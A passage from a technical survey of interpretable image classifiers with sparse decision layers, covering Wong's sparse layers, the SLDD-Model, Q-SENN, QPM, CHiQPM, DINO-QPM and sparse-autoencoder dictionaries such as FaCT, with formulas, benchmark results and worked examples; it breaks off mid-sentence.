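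A successor, Debiased-BERT, was supposed to correct this. Its sparse layer no longer used identity words as evidence of toxicity, but these words made up 43% of the words behind the features that indicated a harmless comment. Wong and colleagues checked this by adding "christianity" to the end of comments that the classifier had correctly flagged. This changed the label to "non-toxic" for 74.4% of them with the sparse layer and 62.2% with the original dense layer. The dense layer's result is more important because it shows that the sparse layer had revealed a fault in the network people were actually using. The examples in the paper are borderline, though, with toxicity scores that fell from 0.51 or 0.52, just above the threshold of 0.5, to between 0.45 and 0.49.

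They ran a similar test on the sentiment classifier. They picked a feature that a positive word in a sentence had activated, then replaced the word with one that had the opposite effect on that feature. Changing "likable" to "irritating" lowered one sentence's score from 0.73 to 0.34. Such swaps reversed the sparse layer's prediction 73.1% of the time and the dense layer's 52.2% of the time. A feature's words were thus a better guide to the decision when the decision depended on few features.

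Photographs have no words to collect, so Wong and colleagues again asked online workers to look for patterns. For each of 1,000 pairs of classes that relied on the same feature, they showed workers the three photographs from each class that activated it most. Using two classes makes the feature easier to isolate, because photographs of marimbas have many things in common, while marimbas and ice lollies share few. Workers said whether they saw a common pattern, described it, and judged whether it belonged to the object or its surroundings. The workers could identify a pattern in 20% more cases for the sparse layer than for the dense one.

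Some of the patterns were in the subject's surroundings. One feature linked chain-link fences to the class "ballplayer", and another linked water to "snorkel". When the researchers edited a fence or water into photographs of other things, the sparse layer switched its prediction to the matching class. The dense layer did so only sometimes, so the refitted sparse layer may have faults of its own.

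Wong and colleagues also traced individual errors to features. For each misclassified photograph, they multiplied each feature's activation by its weight for the predicted class minus its weight for the correct class, then set the feature with the highest result to zero. Changing that one feature corrected 5,673 of the adversarially trained network's errors, or 26% of the total. (The main text gives the share as over 30%, without specifying the network.) Workers who saw these photographs without labels said that the responsible feature matched the picture in 70.7% of cases, compared with 16.6% for a random feature. In most of these errors, then, the network had detected something that people could also see but used it to choose the wrong class. To correct one error that involved a feature for red tips, Wong and colleagues suggest adding pictures of maracas without red tips to the training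 data.

### Adapting the features to the layer

An explanation with 20 to 39 features per class is still long. According to Norrenbrock and colleagues, moving along the path to five features per class lowers the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet50 from 76.1% to 58.0%. The network learned its features for use in groups of 2,048, and Wong's method does not adapt them for use in groups of five.

The SLDD-Model adds this adjustment by fine-tuning for 40 passes through the data. Before selecting the 50 features and fitting the weights with glm-saga, Norrenbrock and colleagues also train the network with an extra loss that spreads its features over the image.

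Unlike XNN, which combines features into new ones, they select features because selection takes less computation and preserves whatever meaning the features already have. Fine-tuning may later change that meaning, so preserving it only provides a better starting point.

### The diversity loss

If a class has only five features and three of them respond to the bird's head, the network has wasted two. The feature diversity loss is meant to prevent this. For each feature $l$, let $m^l_{ij}$ be the value of its feature map in cell $(i,j)$, and let $\hat c$ be the class that the network predicts. The loss first computes a rescaled map

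$$\hat s^{\,l}_{ij} = \frac{\exp(m^l_{ij})}{\sum_{i',j'}\exp(m^l_{i'j'})}\cdot\frac{f_l}{\max_k f_k}\cdot\frac{|w_{\hat c l}|}{\lVert \mathbf{w}_{\hat c}\rVert_2}$$

and then takes the highest value in each cell, adds these up and reverses the sign:

$$L_{\text{div}} = -\sum_{i,j}\max_l\, \hat s^{\,l}_{ij}$$

The first fraction is a softmax over the cells, which turns the map into shares that add up to 1. The second reduces these shares for features that are weak in this image, and the third reduces them for features that matter little for the predicted class.

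Suppose two features are equally active and have equal weights for the class, and all others have a weight of zero. The last fraction is then about 0.71 for both. If both maps concentrate on the same cell, or both spread evenly over the whole image, the highest values add up to 0.71. If they concentrate on different cells, the total is 1.41, so the loss is lower. The loss therefore rewards features that are concentrated and in different places. If the second feature were only a tenth as active as the first, moving it to another cell would raise the total by just 0.07. This keeps the network from assigning absent features to random patches of background to lower the loss.

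Training minimises the usual classification loss plus the diversity loss $L_{\text{div}}$ weighted by $\beta$, with $\beta = 0.196$ for ResNet50. Values of 0.02 or less had almost no effect on accuracy on the bird images, and at 1.96 the diversity loss dominated the classification loss.

XNN's pull-away term compares only when features are active across images, whereas the diversity loss compares only where they respond. The diversity loss therefore pushes apart two features that detect the colour and the texture of the same wing, even though these are different concepts. It also counts two features as diverse if they detect the same yellow plumage on the head and on the belly.

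To measure the effect, Norrenbrock and colleagues use a score called diversity@5. It takes the maps of the five features with the highest weights for the predicted class, applies the softmax to each, adds up the highest value in every cell, and divides by five. Five identical maps score 20%, and five maps concentrated on separate cells score 100%. These are the results for a ResNet50 on CUB-2011:

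| | Dense baseline | 2,048 features, before fine-tuning | 2,048 features, after | 50 features, before fine-tuning | 50 features, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without diversity loss | 86.6% | 81.8% | 85.3% | 79.5% | 83.4% |
| Accuracy with diversity loss | 86.6% | 84.0% | 86.5% | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| Diversity without diversity loss | 50.2% | 46.0% | 43.4% | 48.0% | 46.5% |
| Diversity with diversity loss | 98.9% | 69.9% | 71.9% | 65.2% | 72.6% |

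The loss does not change the accuracy of the dense network, which has more features than it needs. It adds about two points to the sparse layers before fine-tuning, but with 50 features only 0.6 of a point remains afterwards. The gain after fine-tuning was larger on other data, for example two points on photographs of aircraft. On the birds, other training details affect accuracy much more than the loss does. *Q-SENN*, from the same group, reports 85.7% for the SLDD-Model on the same birds, 1.7 points above the 84.0% in the table.

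The large rise in diversity is less surprising, because the diversity score and the loss are almost the same formula, as Norrenbrock and colleagues acknowledge. They tried two earlier losses designed to separate features, and neither raised the diversity of the 50-feature model above 53% or its accuracy above 83%.

A further test suggests that diversity alone does not improve accuracy. Without the factor for how active a feature is, diversity reached 73.3%, slightly higher than with the full loss, but accuracy was 83.4%, the same as with no diversity loss. Spreading the features out seems to help only if the features are present in the image.

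### One feature at a time

To choose the 50 features, Norrenbrock and colleagues use a version of glm-saga that treats all the weights of a feature as a group. On CUB-2011, each feature has a vector of 200 weights, one per species, and the vector's length, $\lVert \mathbf{w}_j\rVert_2$, measures the feature's overall importance. The solver shrinks the whole vector at each step and sets it to zero if its length falls below the threshold, so a feature is available either to all classes or to none.

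The selection starts with no features. In each round, the solver lowers the penalty until one feature gets non-zero weights, adds it to the chosen set, and starts again with that feature allowed. Among the features not yet chosen, the solver keeps only the one with the longest vector, so each round adds exactly one. The set is complete after 50 rounds.

Ranking all 2,048 features once and taking the top 50 would be quicker, but those 50 could include many near-copies of one useful feature. Step-by-step selection is less likely to add a near-copy of a feature it has already chosen, because the near-copy can do little to reduce the remaining errors. However, the procedure never removes a chosen feature, so it may miss a better combination of 50.

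### An average of five

With the pool fixed, glm-saga computes a new path for the 50 features. Norrenbrock and colleagues take a solution with up to ten weights per class and set the smallest weights to zero until the average is five. This appears to help. With all 2,048 features and no fine-tuning, it gives 62.2% on ImageNet, against 58.0% for the five-weight solution taken directly from the path, and on CUB-2011 the figures without the diversity loss are 81.8% and 78.0%. This is probably because a solution with more weights comes from a weaker penalty, which shrinks the important weights less.

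The cut applies to the whole table of weights at once, so classes end up with different numbers of features. Suppose a layer has only two classes, goldfinch and gull. Goldfinch has two weights of 2.0 and 1.5 and eight of 0.2, while gull has eight weights of 0.4 and two of 0.1. Keeping the ten largest of these twenty weights leaves goldfinch with two features and gull with eight, an average of five per class.

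One would expect this pattern when some species stand out and others differ from their relatives in many small ways. It uses a thousand weights efficiently, but gives very short explanations for some species and long ones for others. Norrenbrock and colleagues also exclude classes with fewer than five features when they average the diversity scores.

Because glm-saga standardises the features, the baseline for contributions in an SLDD-Model is the average activation, not the absence of a feature.

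### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning makes the small pool of features usable on ImageNet, raising the 50-feature model's accuracy from 44.8% to 72.8%. It also raises the accuracy of the model with all 2,048 features from 62.2% to 76.7%. On CUB-2011, it adds only two or three points when the diversity loss is used, as the table shows.

The difference has at least two plausible causes. First, with 1,000 ImageNet classes and five features per class, each of the 50 features must serve 100 classes on average, compared with 20 for the birds, so the original features are further from what the new layer needs. Second, Norrenbrock and colleagues started from a ready-made ImageNet network trained without the diversity loss, whereas they had prepared the bird network for sparsity from the beginning.

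With 2,048 features, the fine-tuned sparse ImageNet model is 0.6 points more accurate than the dense baseline. The gain may come from the sparse model's 40 extra passes of training rather than from sparsity, so a fair comparison would also train the dense network further.

Fine-tuning can also lower accuracy. It reduced the average accuracy of the full-pool model from 72.8% to 64.6% with DenseNet121, another common image classifier, on 555 classes of North American birds, and the results varied greatly between runs. With 50 features, fine-tuning the same network raised accuracy from 71.0% to 80.5%. Norrenbrock and colleagues take this as a sign that sharing features helps training.

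### Why a large pool breeds class detectors

An explanation with five features per class is short, but it may not be informative. If all five features for "goldfinch" are goldfinch detectors, the explanation amounts to "it is a goldfinch because it looks like a goldfinch". The SLDD-Model with an unrestricted feature pool comes close to this for many classes. It uses 719 features, each shared by an average of 1.4 bird species. Without the diversity loss, it uses 912.

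Fine-tuning encourages this. For an image of class $c$, the classification loss changes with the activation of feature $j$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_j} = \sum_k p_k\, w_{kj} - w_{cj}$$

Suppose only the goldfinch class uses the feature, with a positive weight $w$, and the network gives that class a probability of $p$. On a photograph of a goldfinch, the loss changes with the activation at a rate of $-w(1-p)$, so training raises the activation. On any other photograph the rate is $wp$, so training lowers it. Training a goldfinch detector would make the same corrections, and no other class pushes the feature to become more general.

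If 20 species share the feature with equal weights, $p$ becomes their combined probability. Training then raises the activation on all 20 and lowers it on the other 180. A higher activation can't favour one of the 20 over another, so the feature has to detect the whole group. Sharing is unavoidable with a pool of only 50 features for 200 species.

But the weights in an SLDD-Model differ in size. If a feature has a weight of 2 for one species and 0.5 for the other 19, a high activation still favours that one species, and the feature can become mostly a detector for it. *Q-SENN* makes this argument for giving all non-zero weights the same size, and its measurements support it. They include a score called dependence, which is meant to expose class detectors and is better when lower. On CUB-2011, the score was 49.2% for a conventionally trained network with five features per class from the full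 pool, and 46.9% for the SLDD-Model. On ImageNet, the figures were 53.6% and 47.3%. Reducing the pool to 50 features therefore removed only a small part of the problem.

Sharing also carries a risk, because training requires a feature to respond to all the classes in its group but does not require it to respond for the same reason. *MonoQPM* examines later networks that use the same sequence of diversity loss, selection and fine-tuning. Some were trained on a mixture of birds and cars and developed features that served classes of both kinds. The clearest example responds to one pattern on certain birds and to an unrelated one on certain cars. Such a feature no longer detects only a single class, but a person would not find a property that its classes share.

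## Giving every class a fixed short list of features

The SLDD-Model's weights differ in size, so a shared feature can end up mostly detecting one class. *Q-SENN*, short for "quantized self-explaining neural network", therefore gives all non-zero weights the same size. Its successor QPM also drops negative weights and gives every class exactly five features, so a list of those features fully describes the class.

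### For, against or neutral

Q-SENN begins as the SLDD-Model does, by training with the diversity loss, selecting 50 features and computing a path of sparse layers with glm-saga. It then takes the solution with the weakest penalty, in which most weights are very small, and sets a threshold $\epsilon$ so that an average of five weights per class remain. For 200 bird species, these are the 1,000 weights with the largest absolute values. The surviving weights keep their signs but all get the same size $\alpha$, the average of their absolute values:

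$$w^{Q}_{cj} = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } w_{cj} \ge \epsilon \\ -\alpha & \text{if } w_{cj} \le -\epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the remaining weights were 1.2, 0.8, −0.7 and 0.5, the common weight would be 0.8 and they would become 0.8, 0.8, −0.8 and 0.8. A feature therefore counts for a class, counts against it, or has no effect. In the paper's example, having four legs might count for a dog breed and a cat-like feature might count against it, while most features, such as colour, would be neutral.

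When a feature activates more strongly, it now raises the logits of all the classes that use it by the same amount, so training pushes the feature to respond to all of those classes.

After this rounding, the network trains for ten passes through the data with the layer frozen, so that the features adapt to it. Then glm-saga fits a new layer to the changed features, and the rounding and fine-tuning start again. The process runs for four rounds, the last with 40 passes. The network keeps the same 50 features throughout, but the classes that use each feature can change.

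The cycle is meant to remove assignments that rest on coincidences. For example, if a species was usually photographed near lakes, the first layer may assign it a feature for water. Fine-tuning then moves that feature towards whatever its classes have in common, which may weaken the link enough for the next fit to drop it. In a trial of eight rounds, fewer assignments changed each time, and most of the adaptation was over by the fourth.

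### Dependence and misleading backgrounds

To detect class detectors, *Q-SENN* measures how much a decision depends on its most important feature. For each photograph, the researchers take the absolute contributions to the predicted class $\hat c$ and divide the largest by their sum:

$$\gamma = \frac{\max_j |w_{\hat c j} f_j|}{\sum_j |w_{\hat c j} f_j|}$$

A model's dependence is the average over all photographs. It would be 20% if every class had five equal contributions, and 100% if one feature made the entire contribution.

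They also tested the model on TravelingBirds, a version of CUB-2011 with misleading backgrounds. In the training photographs, each species always appears against the same kind of scene, so a network can classify by the scene instead of the bird. The test photographs have random scenes. The table separates the effects of the equal weights and of the repeated rounds.

| Model | Dependence on CUB-2011 (lower is better) | Accuracy on TravelingBirds |
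|---|---|---|
| Dense baseline | 10.4% | 39.4% |
| SLDD-Model: unequal weights, one round | 46.9% | 64.1% |
| Equal weights, one round | 29.2% | 63.9% |
| Unequal weights, four rounds | 46.8% | 70.0% |
| Q-SENN: equal weights, four rounds | 30.0% | 67.3% |

The equal weights account for the whole fall in dependence. Part of the fall is arithmetic, because a feature can no longer dominate a decision through a large weight. The dense baseline's low score doesn't show that its features are general either, since it spreads each decision over 2,048 products. Even in a model with five features per class, a class that used five goldfinch detectors with equal activations would have a dependence of 20%, the best possible value for five features, although none of the detectors would be general.

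The measure does expose obvious class detectors. PyTorch, a software library, offers two sets of trained weights for ResNet50 on ImageNet. With the newer set, one of the 2,048 features supplies 44% of an average decision, compared with 3% for the older set. A sparse layer on the newer features reaches 66% accuracy with an average of 1.1 features per class, so many of these features must already detect whole classes. The researchers therefore used the older set.

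On TravelingBirds, the improvement over the SLDD-Model comes from the repeated rounds, and the equal weights reduce it. The repeated rounds also involve 70 passes of fine-tuning instead of 40, so some of the gain may come from longer training. Fitting a five-feature layer to an ordinary network without fine-tuning gives 36.0%, less than the dense baseline, so a network needs features adapted to the sparse layer to resist the misleading backgrounds.

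How much Q-SENN helps also depends on the underlying network. With DenseNet121, it reached 59.6%, against 56.1% for the SLDD-Model. With Inception-v3, another image classifier, it fell slightly behind, at 50.5% against 51.9%.

### From signed weights to a list

Q-SENN averages five features per class, but the number varies between classes, and each class also has a bias. *QPM*, the "Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model", reports that on ImageNet, Q-SENN produced nine pairs of classes whose weights had a cosine similarity above 99%. With 50 features and only three possible values for each weight, this means that the two classes in each pair have identical weights. Their logits then differ only by their biases, so the model can never predict the class with the lower bias.

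QPM gives every class $c$ a list $S_c$ of exactly five features, each with a weight of 1, and no bias:

$$y_c = \sum_{j \in S_c} f_j$$

A feature's contribution is now its activation. Training standardises the features once, before fine-tuning, to put them on a comparable scale. An activation can therefore be negative, so a feature on a class's list can count against the class in a photograph where it is unusually weak.

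To see whether every class needs the same number of features, the researchers also built a version with an average of five features per class and a bias to compensate for short lists. It was less accurate on birds and about as accurate on cars. Features used by classes with short lists were also less general. This makes sense because a class with only one or two features must be distinguished from the others by those features alone.

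### The quadratic program

QPM selects 50 of the network's 2,048 features and assigns five of them to each class. It makes all these choices together, whereas the SLDD-Model picks features one at a time.

Let $s_d$ be 1 if QPM keeps feature $d$ and 0 if not, and let $w_{cd}$ be 1 if class $c$ uses it. For the birds, this makes 411,648 yes-or-no variables. QPM looks for the values that maximise

$$\sum_{c,d} a_{cd}\, w_{cd}\, s_d \;-\; \sum_{d,d'} r_{dd'}\, s_d\, s_{d'} \;+\; \sum_d b_d\, s_d$$

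under the conditions

$$\sum_d s_d = 50, \qquad \sum_d w_{cd}\, s_d = 5 \ \text{ for every } c, \qquad \sum_d w_{cd}\, w_{c'd}\, s_d < 5 \ \text{ for every pair } c \neq c'$$

The products of variables make the program quadratic. The first sum rewards assigning features to classes they correlate with. The number $a_{cd}$ is the correlation, over the training photographs, between the activation of feature $d$ and a label that is 1 for photographs of class $c$ and 0 for all others.

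The second sum penalises similar features. Each feature has a correlation with every class, and $r_{dd'}$ is the cosine similarity between two features' sets of correlations, with negative values replaced by zero. Suppose QPM may keep two of three candidates. Yellow plumage would add 0.9 to the first sum, a near-copy 0.8, and a black cap 0.5. The two yellow features have a similarity of 0.6, which the formula counts twice, once for each order of the pair. Keeping both would give $0.9 + 0.8 - 1.2 = 0.5$, while keeping yellow plumage and the cap would give $0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4$, so QPM keeps yellow plumage and the cap. In the full model, adding this penalty alone reduced the average similarity between a feature and its closest match from 33.9% to 22.7%.

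Two features are "similar" here if they are associated with the same classes, even if they respond to different parts of the bird. If a wing feature and a beak feature both occur in the same 20 species, using both is little better than using one for telling species apart, although a reader might find the pair informative.

The third sum favours localised features. It applies the diversity loss's softmax to each feature map. The value of $b_d$ is based on the highest resulting share, averaged over photographs with more weight on those where the feature is active. A designer can also use this term for other preferences. On TravelingBirds, the researchers favoured features that peak away from the edges of the picture, in areas more likely to show the bird than the scenery, and accuracy improved.

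The last condition forbids two classes from having the same list. It applies to 19,900 pairs of bird species and almost 500,000 pairs of ImageNet classes, which makes the full problem too hard to solve directly. The researchers therefore start with a simpler version that fixes only the total number of assignments, at five times the number of classes. After solving it, they look for classes with too few features or identical lists, add conditions for those classes, and solve again from a good starting point. The new conditions cover only features that have already appeared in a solution. The researchers also set small similarities $r_{dd'}$ to zero, as long as 50 features can still be found without any similarity penalty.

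The simplified problem usually takes less than four hours to solve for the bird data and about eleven for ImageNet, on an ordinary processor. The number of training photographs doesn't affect the solving time because the program only uses their correlations. On ImageNet, QPM took 4,260 minutes to get from the dense network to the finished model, compared with about 7,100 for the SLDD-Model. On the bird data, QPM was slower, taking 298 minutes compared with 115.

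QPM's solution is close to optimal for the original problem but not guaranteed to be optimal. Three days of computing with 250 GB of memory produced solutions with objective values 0.5% higher on average. The resulting models were 0.1 percentage points less accurate, so a better solution to the program does not necessarily make a better classifier. The program scores features before fine-tuning changes them.

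### When two lists differ by one feature

With $\binom{50}{5} = 2{,}118{,}760$ possible lists of five, classes can have very similar lists without having identical ones. If classes A and B share four features, these cancel in the comparison:

$$y_A - y_B = f_a - f_b$$

Here $f_a$ is the activation of the feature that only A uses, and $f_b$ is the activation of the feature that only B uses. For instance, if $f_a$ is 2.1 and $f_b$ is 0.4, A leads B by 1.7, however strong the four shared features are.

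In a QPM trained on ImageNet, Rottweilers and Dobermans share four features and differ in one, which responds to the head. This implies that the model will have difficulty telling the breeds apart when the head isn't clearly visible. *QPM* shows photographs in which the model confused them when something hid the head or the dog's pose obscured its shape. These examples were selected, but they show how a reader can use a global explanation to predict errors.

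The comparison with a third breed is longer. The black and tan coonhound's list contains both the Rottweiler's and the Doberman's head feature, as well as a neck feature that pandas and bears also use. It shares only two of the other features with the Rottweiler. The difference between these two breeds is

$$y_{\text{coonhound}} - y_{\text{Rottweiler}} = f_{\text{Doberman head}} + f_{\text{neck}} - f_1 - f_2$$

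where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the two features that the coonhound lacks. If a photograph shows mainly the head, these may be too weak to favour the Rottweiler, and the model does confuse the breeds in such photographs.

QPM learned to distinguish the bronzed cowbird from the shiny cowbird by its red eye, the same mark that birdwatchers use. Among photographs of just these two species, the feature's activation was higher by almost four times its average when the eye was red. Across all species, the feature was much less sensitive to red eyes because it also responded to other things. The researchers suspect that QPM's features often have one meaning among similar classes and several across the whole dataset, but they call their evidence anecdotal. With QPM, a reader can therefore trust the name "red eye" when comparing the two cowbirds, but not when comparing a cowbird with a gull. *MonoQPM* addresses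 this by splitting features into separate concepts.

### General, contrasting and grounded

*QPM* replaces the dependence score with class-independence, which is calculated from the activations themselves. For each feature, the researchers subtract its lowest activation from all its activations, add up the results over all training photographs, and find the class that contributes the largest share of the total. Class-independence is 1 minus that share, averaged over features.

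Their "contrastiveness" score measures how clearly a feature is either on or off. They calculate it by fitting two bell curves to the feature's activations and subtracting the curves' overlap from 1.

Structural grounding compares the model's view of the classes with that of human annotators. CUB-2011 records how often each species shows each of 312 attributes, so the researchers could find the 25 most similar pairs of species. They add up the cosine similarities between the model's weights for these pairs and divide by the sum of the similarities between the annotated attributes. These are the results for CUB-2011:

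| | Dense baseline | SLDD-Model | Q-SENN | QPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-independence | 98.0% | 96.2% | 95.5% | 97.0% |
| Contrastiveness | 74.4% | 87.2% | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| Structural grounding | 34.0% | 29.2% | 23.4% | 47.9% |

Q-SENN ranks below the SLDD-Model on class-independence but far above it on dependence. Class-independence, the newer measure, also gives high scores to features that mainly detect one class but activate slightly for all the others. Suppose a feature has an average activation of 5 for goldfinches and 1 for each of the other 199 species. The goldfinch's share is 5/204, so the feature scores 97.5%. A feature that responds equally to 20 species and not at all to the others scores only 95%, although it is far more useful as a shared concept. Extreme cases do score lower. PIP-Net, a design that compares parts of a photograph with learned prototypes, scores 75.6%,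 and some of its features have 99% of their activation on a single class.

QPM's lead in contrastiveness doesn't extend to ImageNet, where it scored 89.3%, below the SLDD-Model's 93.4%.

The result for structural grounding is easier to interpret because the similarity between two of QPM's classes is the number of features they share, divided by five. The annotated similarities for pairs of very similar species are near 1 (0.97 for the two cowbirds), so a score of 47.9% means these species share between two and three features on average. Two random lists of five out of 50 features would share half a feature on average. QPM isn't given the annotated similarities, but similar species tend to correlate with the same features and therefore get overlapping lists.

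ImageNet has no such annotations, so the researchers used CLIP, a model that relates pictures and text, to estimate the similarity of class names. By this measure, QPM scored 34.5%, the SLDD-Model 36.9% and Q-SENN 33.2%. The bird result is better evidence, because CLIP's similarity estimates were poor. They rated a lemon and a yawl, a kind of sailing boat, as more alike than a Rottweiler and a Doberman.

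### A list on top of a foundation model

QPM normally fine-tunes the whole network. *DINO-QPM* instead uses DINOv2, a large vision model trained on unlabelled pictures, without changing it. DINOv2 divides a picture into square patches and represents each by a vector, 768 numbers long in the version used for the main results. It also produces one vector for the whole picture, which classifiers usually rely on. DINO-QPM discards this vector because nobody can trace its entries back to places in the picture.

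A small four-layer network converts each patch vector into 512 features. Averaging each feature over all the patches gives the feature vector. The quadratic program then selects 50 features and assigns five of them to each class. Fine-tuning changes only the small network. Since DINOv2 is frozen, its output for each picture needs computing only once, and one pass through the training data takes about 6 seconds, compared with 40 for a ResNet50 QPM.

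Making the small network deeper greatly improved accuracy when the decision layer was sparse, but made no measurable difference when it was dense. XNN also needed non-linear layers to compress a classifier's information into a few features. In both designs, the list is short because a network that people can't read computes the features on it.

Two added penalties, on the average absolute values of the features and of their maps, suppress weak background activity. To test their effect, the researchers introduced "plausibility", the share of the combined map for the predicted class that lies on the bird, with a one-patch margin around its outline. DINO-QPM scored 95.0%, compared with 42.6% for an ordinary linear classifier on DINOv2's summary vector. It kept its accuracy with even shorter lists of four features, drawn from a pool of 40.

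High plausibility does not prove that the classifier used what the map shows. When the researchers fed the summary vector through the same small network and drew the maps from the patches, plausibility rose to 99.2%, although the maps played no part in the decision. They point this out and value DINO-QPM's maps because its features are computed by averaging them.

Even then, a patch's vector can contain information about other parts of the picture, because DINOv2 mixes information between patches. For example, DINO-QPM distinguishes Brewer's blackbird from the rusty blackbird by a feature located at the beak. This agrees with expert advice, but the activation there could also reflect other parts of the picture. The researchers found signs that DINO-QPM relies on this mixing. In a larger version of DINOv2, the average patch vector had almost nothing in common with the summary vector, and accuracy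 was lower, which they attribute to a lack of global context in the patches.

### Making similar classes share more

Pairs of classes that share four features are the easiest to explain, but QPM produces few of them. Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) report in *CHiQPM* that it produces about 26 among the 19,900 pairs in CUB-2011 (0.13%), while random lists would produce about two. Their "Calibrated Hierarchical QPM" adds a condition to the quadratic program so that similar classes share all but one feature.

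To find similar classes, they compare each class's correlations with all the features of the dense network. By default they choose half as many pairs as there are classes, 100 for the birds, so that each species has one close partner on average. After finding a first solution, they relax the condition so that other pairs may replace the chosen ones, as long as the total similarity is at least as high. Structural grounding rises from 47.9% to 75.0%. Some rise is expected when similar classes have to share features, but the program chose the pairs using the network's own features, so the result also shows that those features broadly match the annotations. If the condition covers too many pairs, it forces classes to share features even when they don't have four properties in common, and accuracy falls.

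Lists that overlap this much bring back the problem of class detectors. Suppose the network is given an image of a bronzed cowbird and assigns a probability of 0.9 to that species, 0.0999 to the shiny cowbird, and 0.0001 to all other species together. If only the cowbirds use the four shared features, strengthening one of these can only take probability from the other species, which have just 0.0001. Strengthening the red-eye feature can also take the shiny cowbird's 0.0999. Training therefore pushes the red-eye feature 1,000 times harder than a shared one, and the feature can lower the loss by detecting any sign of a bronzed cowbird, not just a red eye. Norrenbrock and colleagues estimate a ratio of about 4,000 in a similar example based on average activations for the bird data.

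Their remedy is a "feature grounding loss". For each training photograph, it compares the average activation of the five features on the correct class's list with that of the other 45:

$$L_{\text{feat}} = -\frac{\bar f_{\text{on the list}} - \bar f_{\text{not on the list}}}{\max_j f_j}$$

The loss pushes all five features on the list up equally, so the shared ones also keep learning. Dividing by the highest activation prevents the network from lowering the loss just by making all activations larger. CHiQPM also replaces negative activations with zero, so a feature can no longer count against a class that uses it. On the bird data, the loss reduced the share of active features per photograph from 39.9% to 22.3%, or about 11 of the 50, without lowering accuracy.

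With so few active features, CHiQPM can arrange its explanation of a photograph as a tree. It orders each class's features from the strongest to the weakest activation, and classes stay on the same branch as long as their strongest features match. In one photograph of a bronzed cowbird, the eye was pale and hard to see. Two features typical of black birds were clearly active, but the red-eye feature was barely active. CHiQPM could then predict a set of black birds that included the right species, instead of a single species.

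CHiQPM decides how far up the tree to go using conformal prediction, a method that sets a cut-off on separate calibration photographs so that the set of predicted classes includes the correct one at a chosen rate. This rate is guaranteed only on average across new photographs that resemble the calibration set, not for each difficult photograph. At a 10% error rate on the birds, CHiQPM's sets contained 1.73 species on average, compared with 1.32 for a standard conformal method. At 5%, the averages were 9.05 and 2.41. The species in CHiQPM's sets are more similar to each other, but the sets are much larger when the error rate has to be low.

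### What equal weights cannot express

In an SLDD-Model, the table of weights might show that a red forehead counts twice as much for a goldfinch as for a woodpecker. QPM's table can show only that the feature is on both lists. If a red forehead is better evidence for one of the birds, the network has to express this through the activations, which it computes in layers that nobody can read. QPM simplifies the last layer partly by moving such distinctions into these earlier layers.

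In the tests of *Q-SENN*, equal weights did not reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs, but unequal weights were 2.7 points more accurate on TravelingBirds and made the features follow the annotated bird attributes more closely. As a compromise, the researchers tried allowing several sizes of weight. This improved accuracy slightly on TravelingBirds but not generally elsewhere, and with three sizes the features were already about as poorly spread over the bird as in the SLDD-Model.

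Dropping the bias also has a drawback, at least in principle. The datasets in these tests contain similar numbers of photographs for most classes, but where some classes are much rarer, a bias can lower their scores in advance, and a QPM has no bias.

A fixed list of positive features also makes exceptions awkward to describe. *QPM* gives the example of a dataset in which every bird species except one has a black beak. Q-SENN could give that species a negative weight for black beaks and leave the others neutral. QPM might instead put the black beak on every other species' list, using up one of the five places on each. The alternative is a feature for non-black beaks, but only one species would need it, so it would be a class detector.

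## Large feature dictionaries with few features active per image

A network with thousands of features can use one of them for the only bird without a black beak, an exception that QPM handles awkwardly. That feature is inactive for other birds, so it doesn't appear in their explanations.

The same arrangement suits classes whose members look very different. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* gives the example of ImageNet's pineapples, some peeled and others still in the field. A fixed list of five features would have to cover both kinds of photograph. With a large dictionary, the class can use many features overall, with only a few active in each photograph.

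### The sparse autoencoder

Researchers usually obtain such a dictionary by training a sparse autoencoder on the activations of an already trained network. XNN reduces 4,096 values to five, whereas a sparse autoencoder typically expands its input, for instance from 768 values to 24,576, nearly all of them zero.

The encoder takes the network's feature vector $f$, subtracts a constant vector $b_D$, multiplies the result by a matrix of weights, adds a bias and sets negative values to zero:

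$$h = \operatorname{ReLU}\big(W_E(f - b_D) + b_E\big)$$

The result $h$ is the code, with one activation for each dictionary entry. Each entry also has a direction $d_k$, a vector as long as $f$. The decoder multiplies the directions by their activations and adds them up to rebuild the original vector:

$$\hat f = b_D + \sum_k h_k\, d_k$$

Training needs no labels. It minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty on the activations:

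$$\lVert f - \hat f\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k h_k$$

Suppose that, after the subtraction, a goldfinch's feature vector extends 3 units in the direction of a "yellow" entry and 0.3 units in the direction of a "twig" entry. The two directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and $\lambda$ is 1. The best activation for "yellow" minimises $(3-h)^2 + h$, which gives 2.5. For "twig", any positive activation would add more to the penalty than it would remove from the squared error, so the best value is zero. The penalty removes weak entries but also lowers the activations of strong ones. A Top-K autoencoder has no penalty and keeps the $K$ highest activations. With $K = 1$, "yellow" would keep its full value of 3.

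If a linear layer predicts the class from the code, each entry contributes its activation times its weight, and inactive entries contribute nothing. An existing decision layer can even serve without retraining, provided that the dictionary describes the vector it receives. Replacing $f$ with its reconstruction plus the error gives

$$y_c = b_c + w_c^\top b_D + \sum_k (w_c^\top d_k)\, h_k + w_c^\top(f - \hat f)$$

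An entry's weight for class $c$ is now $w_c^\top d_k$, which measures how closely its direction aligns with the class's weights. The last term is the part of the logit that the dictionary does not capture.

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use the same split to test what an entry does. They change its activation, decode the altered code, add the reconstruction error back and compare the network's output with the original. If only a linear layer follows, switching an entry off lowers the logit by exactly its contribution, so the experiment is more informative when more layers follow and the effect is harder to predict.

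Entries in their dictionaries can also be quite specific. One of the 24,576 entries for CLIP responds to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest entry they found for DINOv2 also responds to Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet photographs that activate it most show lamps.

### FaCT: a dictionary inside the network

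*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) inserts a sparse autoencoder between two layers of an image classifier. The later layers receive only the reconstruction, so no part of the decision can bypass the dictionary. All classes share the dictionary's entries, called concepts.

The dictionary can sit many layers before the output, where an ordinary network would not split its logit neatly among the entries. FaCT therefore uses B-cos layers, which have no biases. Each unit in such a layer has a weight vector $w$ of length 1 and computes

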